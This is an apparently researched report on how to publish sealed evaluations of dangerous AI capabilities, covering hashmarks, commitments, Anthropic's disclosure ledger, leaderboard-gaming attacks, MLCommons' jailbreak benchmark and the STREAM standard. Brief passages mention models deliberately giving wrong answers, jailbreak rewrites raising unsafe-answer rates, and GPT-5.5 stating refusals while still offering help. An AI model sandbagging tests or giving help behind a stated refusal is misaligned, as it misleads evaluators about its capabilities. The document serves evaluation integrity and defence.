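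The developer marks its own model's answers and can report any score. If it claims a high score, a sceptic can ask to see a few of the answers in private. No such check exposes a developer that reports a lower score than its model achieved, and developers have more reason to understate a dangerous capability than to overstate it. Bricman concludes that hashmarks are useful only to people who want to know what their own models can do, and hopes that zero-knowledge proofs may eventually fix this. These proofs can show that someone ran a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A hashmark also cannot detect a model that deliberately gives wrong answers.

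Attackers might also use a hashmark to train a dangerous model. Bricman thinks this would be difficult, because nearly correct answers get no credit and each check is slow. But an attacker who has cracked an answer never needs to hash it again, and can train on it as quickly as on any other data.

Bricman proposed the protocol but did not report a trial of it. Judging by its design, it best suits a developer who wants to test an unreleased model without sending anything to an outsider, and whose test questions are harmless to read but have exact and obscure answers. Few tests of dangerous capabilities consist of such questions.

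### CapBencher's random answers

*CapBencher* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes another way to publish a benchmark without fully disclosing its answers. The benchmark's makers rewrite each question so that it has several equally correct answers, then choose one at random and publish only that one. Even a model that always answers correctly will lose marks by chance, because some of its answers will differ from the published ones.

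Suppose a model must work out a number of test tubes and then add either one or two. If the true number is 40, then 41 and 42 are both correct, and the test makers toss a coin to choose which to publish, in this case 41. On a test of 200 such questions, even a perfect model should score only about 50%. A model that scores much higher has probably seen the published answers, since a model that hadn't would get 120 or more right only about three times in a thousand.

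This ceiling provides a way to detect contamination, which hashmarks lack. The paper reports that, across varied benchmarks, models and training methods, the ceiling accurately detected models that had overfitted to the test, meaning they had learned its particular answers. It also reports that the altered benchmark still ranks models in the same order.

However, the alarm can miss a moderate leak. If the model that can answer 65% of the laboratory questions has memorised the published answers to 60 of the 200, then on a CapBencher version with two correct answers per question it would get those 60 right plus about 45 of the other 140, for a score of about 105. A perfect model that had not seen the answers would do at least that well roughly one time in four, so the score would not prove a leak. The alarm is more sensitive for strong models because their scores without a leak are close to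 the ceiling.

Random answers also make small differences between models harder to detect. Models that would score 65% and 60% on the original questions would score about 32.5% and 30% on the altered ones. The gap shrinks by half while the random error stays about the same, so the makers would need nearly four times as many questions to detect the gap equally well.

For hazardous material, the more serious weakness is that the published answer may reveal nearly everything. A reader who sees 41 in the example knows that the true number is 39 or 40. *CapBencher* addresses contamination and gaming, for which it is enough to hide which answer earns the mark. A test of dangerous capabilities must also hide the knowledge itself. Hashmarks are therefore better for keeping obscure answers from attackers, and random answers are better for harmless questions whose answers anyone could guess.

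### Committing to a text without revealing it

A commitment avoids the problem of guessing because nobody needs to check an answer against it before the owner reveals the text. The owner computes

C = H(nonce, text)

where H is a fast hash function such as SHA-3-512, and the nonce is a long random string that the owner uses only once. The owner publishes C and keeps the nonce and the text secret. To open the commitment, the owner reveals both, and anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with C.

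The nonce matters because many texts that testers want to commit to are easy to guess. If a developer publishes a plain hash of the sentence "The model answered 130 of the 200 questions correctly", a reader who guesses the wording can hash the sentence with each of the 201 possible scores and find the real one in a moment. With a random 256-bit nonce, the reader would also have to guess which of about 10⁷⁷ possible strings the developer used. A nonce must therefore stay secret until the opening, whereas a hashmark's salt has to be public so that other people can hash their own answers.

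The owner must keep an exact copy of the text and the nonce. If someone saves the file with an extra space, its hash will no longer match, and if the nonce is lost, the commitment is practically impossible to open. The nonce should have a fixed length so that nobody can later dispute where it ends and the text begins.

Commitments can stop testers from changing a test after they see the results. For example, the makers of the fictional benchmark could make the model's score look lower by dropping 20 questions it answered correctly and reporting 110 out of 180, or 61%, instead of 65%. If they had committed to all 200 questions, the marking points and the danger threshold before the test, an approved checker could detect the change. Preregistration works in the same way, and a commitment lets testers preregister a plan that would be dangerous to publish.

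### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

The AI developer Anthropic has made the largest, or at least the most visible, public use of commitments for dangerous AI findings so far. In April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of these flaws had no patch yet, so it could not safely describe them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

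On 22 May Anthropic opened a public ledger with a SHA-3-512 hash for each finding it had reported or planned to report. The next day, a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), recorded the first count as 1,596 flaws in 281 projects. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries. The company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. The ledger is longer than the list of reported flaws because it also includes findings Anthropic has not yet reported to maintainers and entries it has withdrawn.

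Each entry reveals more as the finding moves through the process:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the maintainers | The hash and a commitment date |
| Anthropic has reported the flaw | Also its status, discovery date and severity ratings |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the project, the type of flaw, an identifier and a page with the details |
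| Anthropic has withdrawn the entry before revealing it | Only the hash and commitment date, marked as withdrawn |

The timing of the last reveal depends on Anthropic's own disclosure deadlines, which appear in a separate policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a revealed entry. A reader downloads the record, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares the result with the ledger. The record has a fixed format, with its fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them. It includes the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw.

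The listed fields do not include a random nonce. This probably does little harm when a record contains a long technical description, because an outsider would have to guess every word. The outsider would also have to guess the record's identifier, which ends in eight apparently random characters and stays secret until the reveal. But Anthropic leaves fields empty when it did not know or commit their contents, and a nearly empty record would be easier to guess. A nonce would remove this doubt and is easy to add, so anyone copying the format should include one.

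### Whether Anthropic has opened its commitments

Anthropic was slow at first to open the ledger's commitments, but it has now opened many of them. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck found in June that the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws and had not changed since its launch. Anthropic had not revealed ten other findings that were past its 90-day deadline. Garrity's second review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), counted 202 fixed findings after a large update in August.

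Readers can now recompute the hashes of the revealed findings, but nobody appears to have published the results of doing so. Garrity compared the ledger's counts, dates and severity ratings, and neither review mentions recomputing a hash.

There is even less evidence about the 15 hashes from April. No public account seems to confirm that anyone has opened all 15 and matched them. If Anthropic had reported all the flaws by the day of the announcement, it would have had to open the last hash by 20 August. But it was still reporting some flaws at the time, so the real deadlines may be later. Comparing the hashes with the ledger would not settle the matter, because the April hashes are SHA-3-224 codes of whole documents and the ledger uses SHA-3-512 codes of structured records. Even the same flaw would have two unrelated codes. The ledger also covers only open-source software, and some of the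 April findings were in closed products.

The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A hash can prove that a text existed by a certain date only if someone other than the owner recorded the hash by then. Coopersmith's message independently recorded the number of flaws, but a number cannot be matched with a document. Each version of the page does carry a hash of all its data, which would help anyone who saved an earlier copy show that the data had changed.

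### What a commitment does not prove

A valid commitment shows that its owner had a particular text by a particular date, but not that the text is true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty".

Anthropic's records include Claude's severity rating of each flaw, and the hashes let readers check that the company did not change it later. Deciding whether a rating is right takes an expert who reads the reports. Among the findings that maintainers had also rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic explains the gap by saying that maintainers often apply rules specific to their projects. The outside security firms that Anthropic hired agreed exactly with Claude in 88% of the cases they reviewed.

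The number of hashes is not good evidence of the number of flaws either. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, and the company warns that these may include false alarms. An owner can also accidentally commit to the same finding more than once. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

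Someone can mislead others by making many commitments and opening only the convenient ones. Before a test, a developer could commit to 201 different reports, one for each possible score from 0 to 200. Whatever happened, it could then open the report with the score it preferred and appear to have known it all along, because every hash would be valid.

The best protection is a complete public list of commitments, with a rule that the owner must eventually open each one or explain why not. Anthropic's ledger meets part of this standard. The company promises never to remove a hash and marks the entries it withdraws, so outsiders can count the unopened commitments. In Garrity's second review, 247 entries were withdrawn or marked as duplicates, more than the 202 that were fixed. Garrity took this as a reason to doubt the company's claim that over 90% of the findings reviewed by its outside firms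 were real.

There are innocent explanations, though. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits the record, since the edited text needs a new hash, and it deliberately counts duplicates of real flaws in its true-positive rate. But outsiders see only a hash and a date for an entry withdrawn before its reveal, so they cannot tell an edited report from a false one. Anthropic could publish a reason for every withdrawal without revealing anything useful to attackers. An independent auditor could also open a random sample of the withdrawn entries in private.

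### Checking 20 of 200 sealed questions

Random sampling also works for a sealed benchmark. Suppose an outside auditor wants to examine only some of the fictional benchmark's 200 hidden questions. If the makers have published a single hash of the whole file, the auditor must read the whole file to verify it. A hash tree lets the makers commit to all 200 questions with one code and reveal them one at a time.

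To build the tree, the makers put each question in a record with its reference answer and marking points, add a separate nonce to each record, and hash the record, which gives 200 codes. They then join the codes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 100 codes, and repeat this to get 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. When the number of codes is odd, the last one moves up unchanged. They publish the final code, called the root, along with the number of questions and the rules for building the tree.

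To open one question, the makers give the auditor its record, its nonce and no more than eight other codes from the tree. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with those codes step by step and checks that the final code matches the published root. If the makers have changed even one word of the record, the final code will not match. These other codes do not reveal the other questions, because each question has its own secret nonce.

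Engineers are considering similar designs for other kinds of records. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers* (El Khatabi, 2026), an individual proposal and not an agreed standard, describes a tree of commitments to data records and ties each finished batch to an outside timestamp. A benchmark's makers should also have someone else timestamp the root, because their own dates, like Anthropic's, would be weak evidence.

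Suppose that 20 of the 200 questions are defective, perhaps because their reference answers are wrong, and the auditor opens 20 at random. The first has a 180 in 200 chance of being sound, the next has a 179 in 199 chance if the first was sound, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a chance of about 11% that the auditor sees no defective questions.

| Defective questions among the 200 | Chance of seeing none in 20 | Chance of seeing none in 40 |
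|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 32% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 11% | 0.9% |

A sample of 20 is therefore good at detecting a badly flawed test but poor at detecting a few errors. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, they can reasonably rule out 27 or more defective questions, since a test with that many would pass less than 5% of the time. Opening 40 questions gives much better evidence but shows a fifth of the hidden test to another person. For very hazardous questions, the makers might prefer to open 20 and have two experts examine each one carefully, because auditors find only the defects they can recognise.

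The makers must not be able to influence which questions the auditor opens. They have to publish the root first, and the auditor should then choose by a random method that neither side controls, such as a public lottery draw. The auditor should not derive the choice from the root, even though the root looks random, because the makers could keep changing a nonce and recomputing the root until the sample contained only sound questions. With 20 defective questions, that would take about nine attempts on average, or less than a second of computing.

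The makers could build a second tree from the model's 200 answers and their marks. The auditor could then open a random sample and mark those answers again. If the makers had marked 20 answers wrongly, a sample of 20 would again miss all of them about 11% of the time. This check cannot show which model and prompts produced the answers, so the auditor also has to watch the test or examine its logs.

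## Reporting only totals and averages

Testers who seal their questions and a model's answers can still publish totals. In 2022 Fabio Urbina of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, and three co-authors did this with a list of molecules. A Swiss government laboratory that studies chemical and biological threats had asked the company how others might misuse its technology. The team changed its drug-design software to favour predicted toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including a known nerve agent. They published that number and a chart of predicted toxicity, but withheld the structures and the details of the method.

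Readers could confirm that similar software and the training data were public, so other companies could probably have done the same. They could not confirm that there were 40,000 structures, or find out how many were near-duplicates or impossible to make. The team did not make or test any of them, and every toxicity figure was a model's prediction. The main evidence for the predictions was that the search had rediscovered a known agent and some close relatives. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Sean Ekins, a co-author who runs the company, explains that he treated this as sufficient validation. The rediscovery shows that the search reached a dangerous region, but not how many of the other molecules were toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect such software, not that the molecules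 it produced were poisonous.

In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues add that established chemical weapons would be easier to make than new ones because the methods are known and partly published. One of these researchers had co-written the original study.

The peer reviewers saw details that readers did not. According to Ekins's later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the editor and reviewers cut more from the paper after the authors had censored it. The published total still led people to email asking for the molecules, which the company refused to share. A count from a small sample might have been better evidence than the total. Outside chemists bound to secrecy could have examined 100 randomly chosen structures and reported how many were distinct and chemically plausible.

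### Five levels of detail

AI testers can usually report results in more ways than a single total or a full list. The jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons published in October 2026 shows most of them. It measures how often AI systems give unsafe answers to plain requests and to the same requests rewritten to get past safeguards. MLCommons tested eight open-weight systems with 264 original requests, called seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazard categories. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. MLCommons calls the difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap.

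| Level of detail | What a checker learns | What an attacker learns | What MLCommons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item: one system's answer to one prompt | Whether the marking was right | A request that works, and perhaps the answer | Withheld it |
| System by topic: one system's results on one hazard | Which safeguards are weak, and whether other tests of that system agree | Which system to use for a particular harm | Withheld it for all 11 hazards |
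| Topic: one hazard, all systems together | Which hazards need better safeguards | Which subjects are worth trying, but not on which system | Published it |
| System overall: one system, all hazards together | How the systems compare | Which systems are generally permissive | Published a grade and a resilience gap |
| All systems and hazards pooled | Whether the problem is widespread | Almost nothing | Published it |

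MLCommons also published results for each broad type of attack across all systems, but not for each system separately. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers.

Results for individual prompts would be especially revealing here because the seed prompts come from MLCommons' public practice set, where anyone could look up the ones that had worked.

The grades are coarser than percentages and mostly relative. A system is "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a fixed reference system. If the reference system answered unsafely 20% of the time, a system that did so 29% of the time would still be "Good". Such a grade helps a buyer choose between systems but does not show whether any of them is safe.

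### What an average hides

The overall rise was 7.57 points, but the change differed widely between hazards. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons and fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. A government that saw only the overall figures would have missed the increase for weapons, which was probably the change it cared about most.

The gap also varied by system, averaging about 21 points for the three smaller ones. If all eight systems count equally, the average for the five larger ones was about −0.5 points ((8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5). Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests, and MLCommons cannot yet explain why. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the automated judge may have misclassified their answers.

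The same thing can happen within one model's score. In the fictional laboratory benchmark, an earlier version might answer 26 of the 40 questions correctly on each of the five topics, while a new version answers 38 correctly on one topic and 23 on each of the others. Both versions score 130 out of 200, but the new one is close to perfect on one topic, which could be the most dangerous.

The makers could publish the highest topic score, 95%, without naming the topic, but the highest of several uncertain scores tends to overstate the model's ability. A model whose true ability was 65% on all five topics would score about 74% on its best one, on average. It is better to set a limit for each topic before the test and publish how many scores exceeded it. With a limit of 85%, this model would exceed it by luck on at least one topic in fewer than one test in a hundred.

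### Margins of error

Under the rule described earlier, MLCommons withheld results for each system on each hazard because it could not give them adequate margins of error. It had few prompts, and its automated judge made too many mistakes.

The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The fictional model's 65% on 200 questions has a margin of about 6.6 points, so the interval runs from roughly 58% to 72%. A score of 65% on a single topic of 40 questions has a margin of about 15 points, so the interval runs from about 50% to 80%. Five topic scores can therefore differ a lot by chance. The formula also works badly near 0% and 100%. If a system gave no unsafe answers to the 24 plain requests on one hazard, the formula would give a margin of zero, but the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 12% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/24)).

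The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so that a correct answer to one does not make a correct answer to another more likely than the model's overall ability would predict. This is often false. If the 200 laboratory questions came in groups of four, with each group about a single experiment, an error about the experiment would probably make all four answers wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the margin would grow from 6.6 points to about 10.

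Rewriting the same few prompts many times causes the same problem. If MLCommons made 11 versions of each of the 24 prompts on a hazard, one system would give 264 answers. If 18% of those answers were unsafe, the formula would give a margin of 4.6 points. But a correlation of 0.3 between answers to versions of the same prompt would double the margin to about 9 points.

### What NIST AI 800-3 proposes

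Before calculating a margin of error, testers have to decide what they want to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the test's makers could have asked.

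Two sources of variation affect these quantities. Let B be the variance between questions, which is large when a model reliably gets some right and others wrong. Let W be the variance within questions, which is large when the model's answer to the same question changes from run to run. With n questions and k runs, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(W / nk)

generalized accuracy: √(B / n + W / nk)

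More runs reduce only the part that depends on W. The steady and erratic models described earlier, and a third in between, can therefore have quite different margins even if all three average 65% over three runs of the 200 questions:

| Model | Margin for these 200 questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: always gets the same 130 right | 0 | 6.6 points |
| Mixed: B and W are equal | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |
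| Erratic: has a 65% chance on every question | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |

If the testers use one run, the simple formula gives 6.6 points in every case. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that this is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Generalized accuracy is usually more relevant to danger, since attackers will ask their own questions. But estimating it requires a fair sample of possible questions. MLCommons looked for seed prompts that had produced unsafe answers from at least two of 12 trial systems but safe answers from most of the others, and reviewers then picked those that were clear and easy to rewrite. Because the prompts were not chosen at random, the reported percentages describe only these prompts and might be quite different for a random set of requests on the same hazards.

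Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, the method mentioned earlier for comparing two sealed tests. It treats question difficulty as a random draw from a larger pool. In their trials it gave narrower margins than simple averaging. It also estimates B and W separately, which can reveal differences that don't show in an average. For example, the tested AI models scored about 83% on each of two public tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies, but their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table task.

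The method needs more assumptions, and NIST notes that testers can check some of them against the data. Readers of a sealed test can't check them because they don't have the results for each question. The makers should therefore publish the simple margin alongside the narrower one and let an approved checker examine the statistical model.

### When the judge is wrong

None of these margins accounts for marking errors. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that its automated judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The judge outputs only a verdict, with no measure of confidence, so MLCommons could not include its errors in a margin. Testing more prompts would not help, because a judge that is too strict would mark the extra answers too strictly as well.

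The published error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe answers, it would report at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe even for systems that gave no unsafe ones, yet it reported only 18.65%. The standard correction for marking errors would give a true rate of −42%, which is impossible. MLCommons probably measured the errors on a harder set of answers, 859 marked by people and drawn from 15 prompts and 12 systems. The benchmark may have contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

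Readers therefore cannot correct the published percentages, and MLCommons warns against treating them as precise. The human marks are uncertain too. Nine reviewers agreed well on the final verdict for 40 answers (reliability 0.88), but one person marked nearly all the rest. MLCommons hopes that comparing every system with the same reference will cancel some of the judge's errors, but accepts that those errors may differ between systems.

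This supports the decision to withhold the finer results. It also means the margin-of-error rule should arguably cover the pooled results, which have smaller sampling errors but come from the same judge.

### How totals leak

Readers can sometimes recover withheld details by arithmetic. MLCommons' result for plain requests about weapons, 3.65%, is an average over 24 prompts and eight systems, or 192 answers. The only count that gives this percentage is seven unsafe answers, so at least one of the eight systems gave none. Rounding to 4% would hardly hide this, because the count could then only be seven or eight. The same precision helps a checker, who can convert all 11 percentages into counts, add them up to 234 out of 2,112 and confirm the overall figure of 11.08%.

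Readers can work out unpublished results by subtraction. If the makers of the fictional benchmark publish the total and four of the five topic scores, anyone can calculate the fifth. If they later drop a faulty question and the score changes from 130 out of 200 to 129 out of 199, readers know that the model had answered that question correctly.

The leak is much worse if a developer can submit answers repeatedly and see a new score each time. Suppose the 200 hidden questions have yes-or-no answers and the developer's score is 130. The developer changes its answer to the first question and resubmits. If the score rises to 131, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 129, the old one was. After 200 changes, the developer knows the whole key. With written answers, a rise in the score also confirms a guess. A hashmark has the same weakness, but the attacker must compute a slow hash for every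 guess.

A developer can also inflate its score without learning any single answer for certain. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions that works as follows:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of those sets gave.

Each set that scored above average contains slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, 100 random submissions would raise the expected score to about 65%, although the program would still get 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt prove that this false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

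Honest developers can cause a milder form of this by keeping whatever changes happen to raise their score. A developer that wants a low score on dangerous capabilities could also use repeated scoring to find out which questions to train its model to refuse.

### Limits, rounding and noise

The simplest remedy is to limit submissions. A total out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three submissions can therefore reveal at most 23 bits of a 200-bit answer key. The published score stays exact, but developers cannot use the sealed test to measure their progress, and a software fault may waste one of their attempts.

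Rounding scores loses little precision but gives weak protection. Rounding to the nearest five points moves a score by at most 2.5 points, which is small compared with a margin of 6.6 points. It also hides most changes to a single answer, but a developer can get around this. Starting from 130 right answers, the developer spoils answers one by one until the published score drops from 65% to 60%, then restores the last one. The score is now just high enough to round up to 65%, so changing any other correct answer to a wrong one makes the published score drop again. Blum and Hardt's voting attack also still works when scores are rounded to steps as large as 1/√n, which for 200 questions is about seven points.

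Testers can instead add random noise to each score. Changing one answer moves the score by only half a point, so noise with a standard deviation of five points would hide the change. But it would also widen the margin of error from 6.6 points to about 12. Testers would also have to limit submissions, because a developer could otherwise submit the same answers 400 times and average the results to cut the noise to a quarter of a point.

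Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats that previous best. With a margin of five points, a developer that starts at 65% can see at most seven new scores, however often it submits. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the contest's ordinary scoring.

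That contest used 3,600 test items for its public ranking, and the Ladder is less reliable with few items. For k submissions and n questions, its guaranteed error is roughly (log k / n)^(1/3), ignoring a constant factor. With 100 submissions and 200 questions, that is about 28 percentage points, too large to be useful. A version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically would leave the published score unchanged after one corrected answer in a set of 200, but would update it after two.

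Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, defeated the Ladder in a simulation with about 40 test items. The task was to predict a quantity from 1,000 measurements unrelated to it. In each of ten rounds, the attack tried every remaining measurement and kept the one that produced the last improvement in the score. The published error fell to about 40% of the error from guessing the average, though the predictions were worthless on new data. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, so even a generous limit on submissions would have stopped it.

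Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest scoring each submission on random resamples of the test items and publishing the average. Using more resamples makes the score more precise but leaks more information about the test items. The method did better than the Ladder in their experiments, but testers still have to choose how much precision to give up.

Any limit should apply to a whole organisation, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that even with the Ladder, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

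| Remedy, for 200 questions | Cost in precision | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Three submissions per organisation | None for the published score | At most 23 bits of the key |
| Rounding to five points | Up to 2.5 points | Most of the key, after a few extra submissions |
| Noise of five points | Margin grows from 6.6 to about 12 points | The key, if the developer can average many scores |
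| Ladder with a five-point margin | Developers don't see smaller gains, or any losses | A little with each new best score |

The Ladder is also awkward for testing dangerous capabilities, because a developer that has tried to remove such a capability needs to know whether the score fell. A strict limit on submissions is the best protection for a small sealed test. Scores can also be rounded to whole percentages, because the decimals mean little on a test that small. A large test that developers use often may also justify using the Ladder or adding noise to the scores.

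### The least that testers should publish

If the questions and answers stay sealed, readers need enough statistics to judge how much to trust the total. The fictional benchmark's makers could publish the following without naming a topic or revealing a question. In this example, the main score comes from the first of the three runs, and the model has the uneven topic scores described earlier.

| Statistic | Example |
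|---|---|
| Size of the test | 200 questions, 40 on each of five unnamed topics |
| Score as a count | 130 of 200, or 65% |
| Margin of error, with its method and purpose | 58–72%, for similar questions, assuming independence |
| Score in every run | 130, 127 and 134 |
| Topics above a limit set in advance | One of five exceeded 85% |
| Refusals and missing answers | Six refusals, counted as wrong |
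| Exclusions | No questions dropped; no runs repeated |
| Marking errors in both directions | In a second marking of 60 answers from this test, one of 30 passes and two of 30 fails were wrong |
| Scores given to the developer | One, out of a maximum of three |

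## What the published report should contain

Statistics like these show how precise a score is, but to judge what it means for safety, readers also need to know which danger the test was about, how hard the testers tried and what the developer decided as a result. STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", lists 28 criteria for what a model report should state about its chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025, with an invented example for each criterion and a three-page template.

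STREAM began with an earlier checklist by one team member. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, then combined their drafts, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. The team changed or dropped criteria that the experts considered too sensitive. Five people scored two real model reports with a near-final version to see whether different assessors would reach similar results. The team clarified the wording afterwards but did not report how often the five had agreed, although developers who follow STREAM are meant to report that figure for their own markers.

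### The six groups of criteria

Three criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat. The developer should describe the likely attacker, the kind of misuse and the model ability that would help, print at least one test question with its answer, and state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. Without those score thresholds, a reader cannot tell whether 65% is alarming. Often a test can provide strong evidence in only one direction. In one of STREAM's examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower probably lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a higher score is only weak evidence of danger and calls for further testing.

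The largest group, with nine criteria, covers how the makers built and marked the test. STREAM asks for the number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and details of the markers, with separate criteria for people and AI judges. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects a capable model or lenient marking. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI judges recognised models from their own family and gave them higher marks. STREAM therefore asks how closely an AI judge agreed with human experts, but it accepts a rank correlation as the measure. Error rates in both directions are more useful, because a judge that gave every answer two points too many would still rank the answers perfectly and could push a model's score over a danger threshold.

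STREAM asks for details of how the model's abilities were elicited, including the exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Removing safeguards does not always produce a model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, which suggests that the training used to remove refusals can also damage ability. Testers should therefore report scores both with and without safeguards.

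Counting refusals can mislead too. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one task in a protein-design workflow, the model stated a refusal in every run but often went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. A reader who saw only the refusal count would wrongly conclude that the model had given no help.

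For the model's performance, STREAM calls for suitable summary figures (usually the average and the best score), a margin of error, the number of runs, and results under different test conditions. If any of these is missing, readers cannot tell typical behaviour from the worst case. In STREAM's example, an imaginary model averages 47.3% with the standard setup and 52.6% with better supporting software. With more computing resources and the best of five answers, it reaches 63.7%. If the danger threshold were 60%, a developer that published only the first figure would conceal the only result above it.

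The baseline criteria cover what the model's score is compared with, usually the performance of human experts. The developer should state how many people took part, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and pay they received. Poorly motivated participants set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The number of questions each person answered also matters. On one of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

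A developer without a human baseline should explain why it has none and offer another comparison. Earlier models are the easiest choice, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last, even as capabilities reach a dangerous level.

The last five criteria concern the developer's interpretation of the results. The developer should link its conclusion to the evidence, state which results would have changed that conclusion, and forecast how the model's abilities may grow after release. It should also report how long its staff had to study the results before release and whether they seriously disagreed. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests influenced the decision. If a developer names no result that would have raised its risk rating, it might have chosen the same rating whatever the score.

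### How STREAM scores a report

An assessor gives the report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it contains only a defined minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, to earn half a point for the model version, a developer must identify the version it tested and the safeguards in place. To earn the full point if that version differs from the released one, the developer must also estimate how much the two differ in ability.

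Only information in the model report itself counts. If a developer uses a public benchmark whose makers measured human performance, the developer gets no credit for that baseline unless its report repeats the figures. This way, readers don't have to assemble the evidence from several documents.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer can earn full credit for reporting on its answer key even if it admits that nobody checked the key. It can also earn full credit for reporting on an AI judge if it explains why it did not compare the judge with people. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a badly flawed test can score well, and they warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

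The total score can also hide important omissions. A report loses one point for omitting the model version, the same as for omitting a forecast, though a result can be impossible to interpret without the version. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. Half points give credit for partial efforts, but readers should check which criteria each report fails to meet before comparing totals.

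### Withheld details and attestations

STREAM allows developers to omit hazardous details without losing points. The developer instead gives the details to an independent party, such as a national AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement, called an attestation, in the model report. STREAM marks some criteria as likely to need this, particularly elicitation, and allows it for others.

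Developers should label each omission where it occurs. In STREAM's example of a redacted answer, one label replaces four steps of a protocol and gives their approximate length as 600 words. Readers learn how long and detailed the answer was without learning the steps. SecureBio similarly replaces sensitive phrases in its quotes from GPT-5.5 with bracketed descriptions such as "dual-use objective". Developers should also state in each label whether they left the material out to prevent misuse, contamination or commercial loss.

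STREAM explains when developers need an attestation but gives little guidance on what it should contain. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 provides most of the necessary information, although it was not written as an attestation.

| What an attestation should state | What SecureBio reported | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | SecureBio, including three scientists with doctorates and 36 years of combined laboratory experience | Whether the reviewers were competent |
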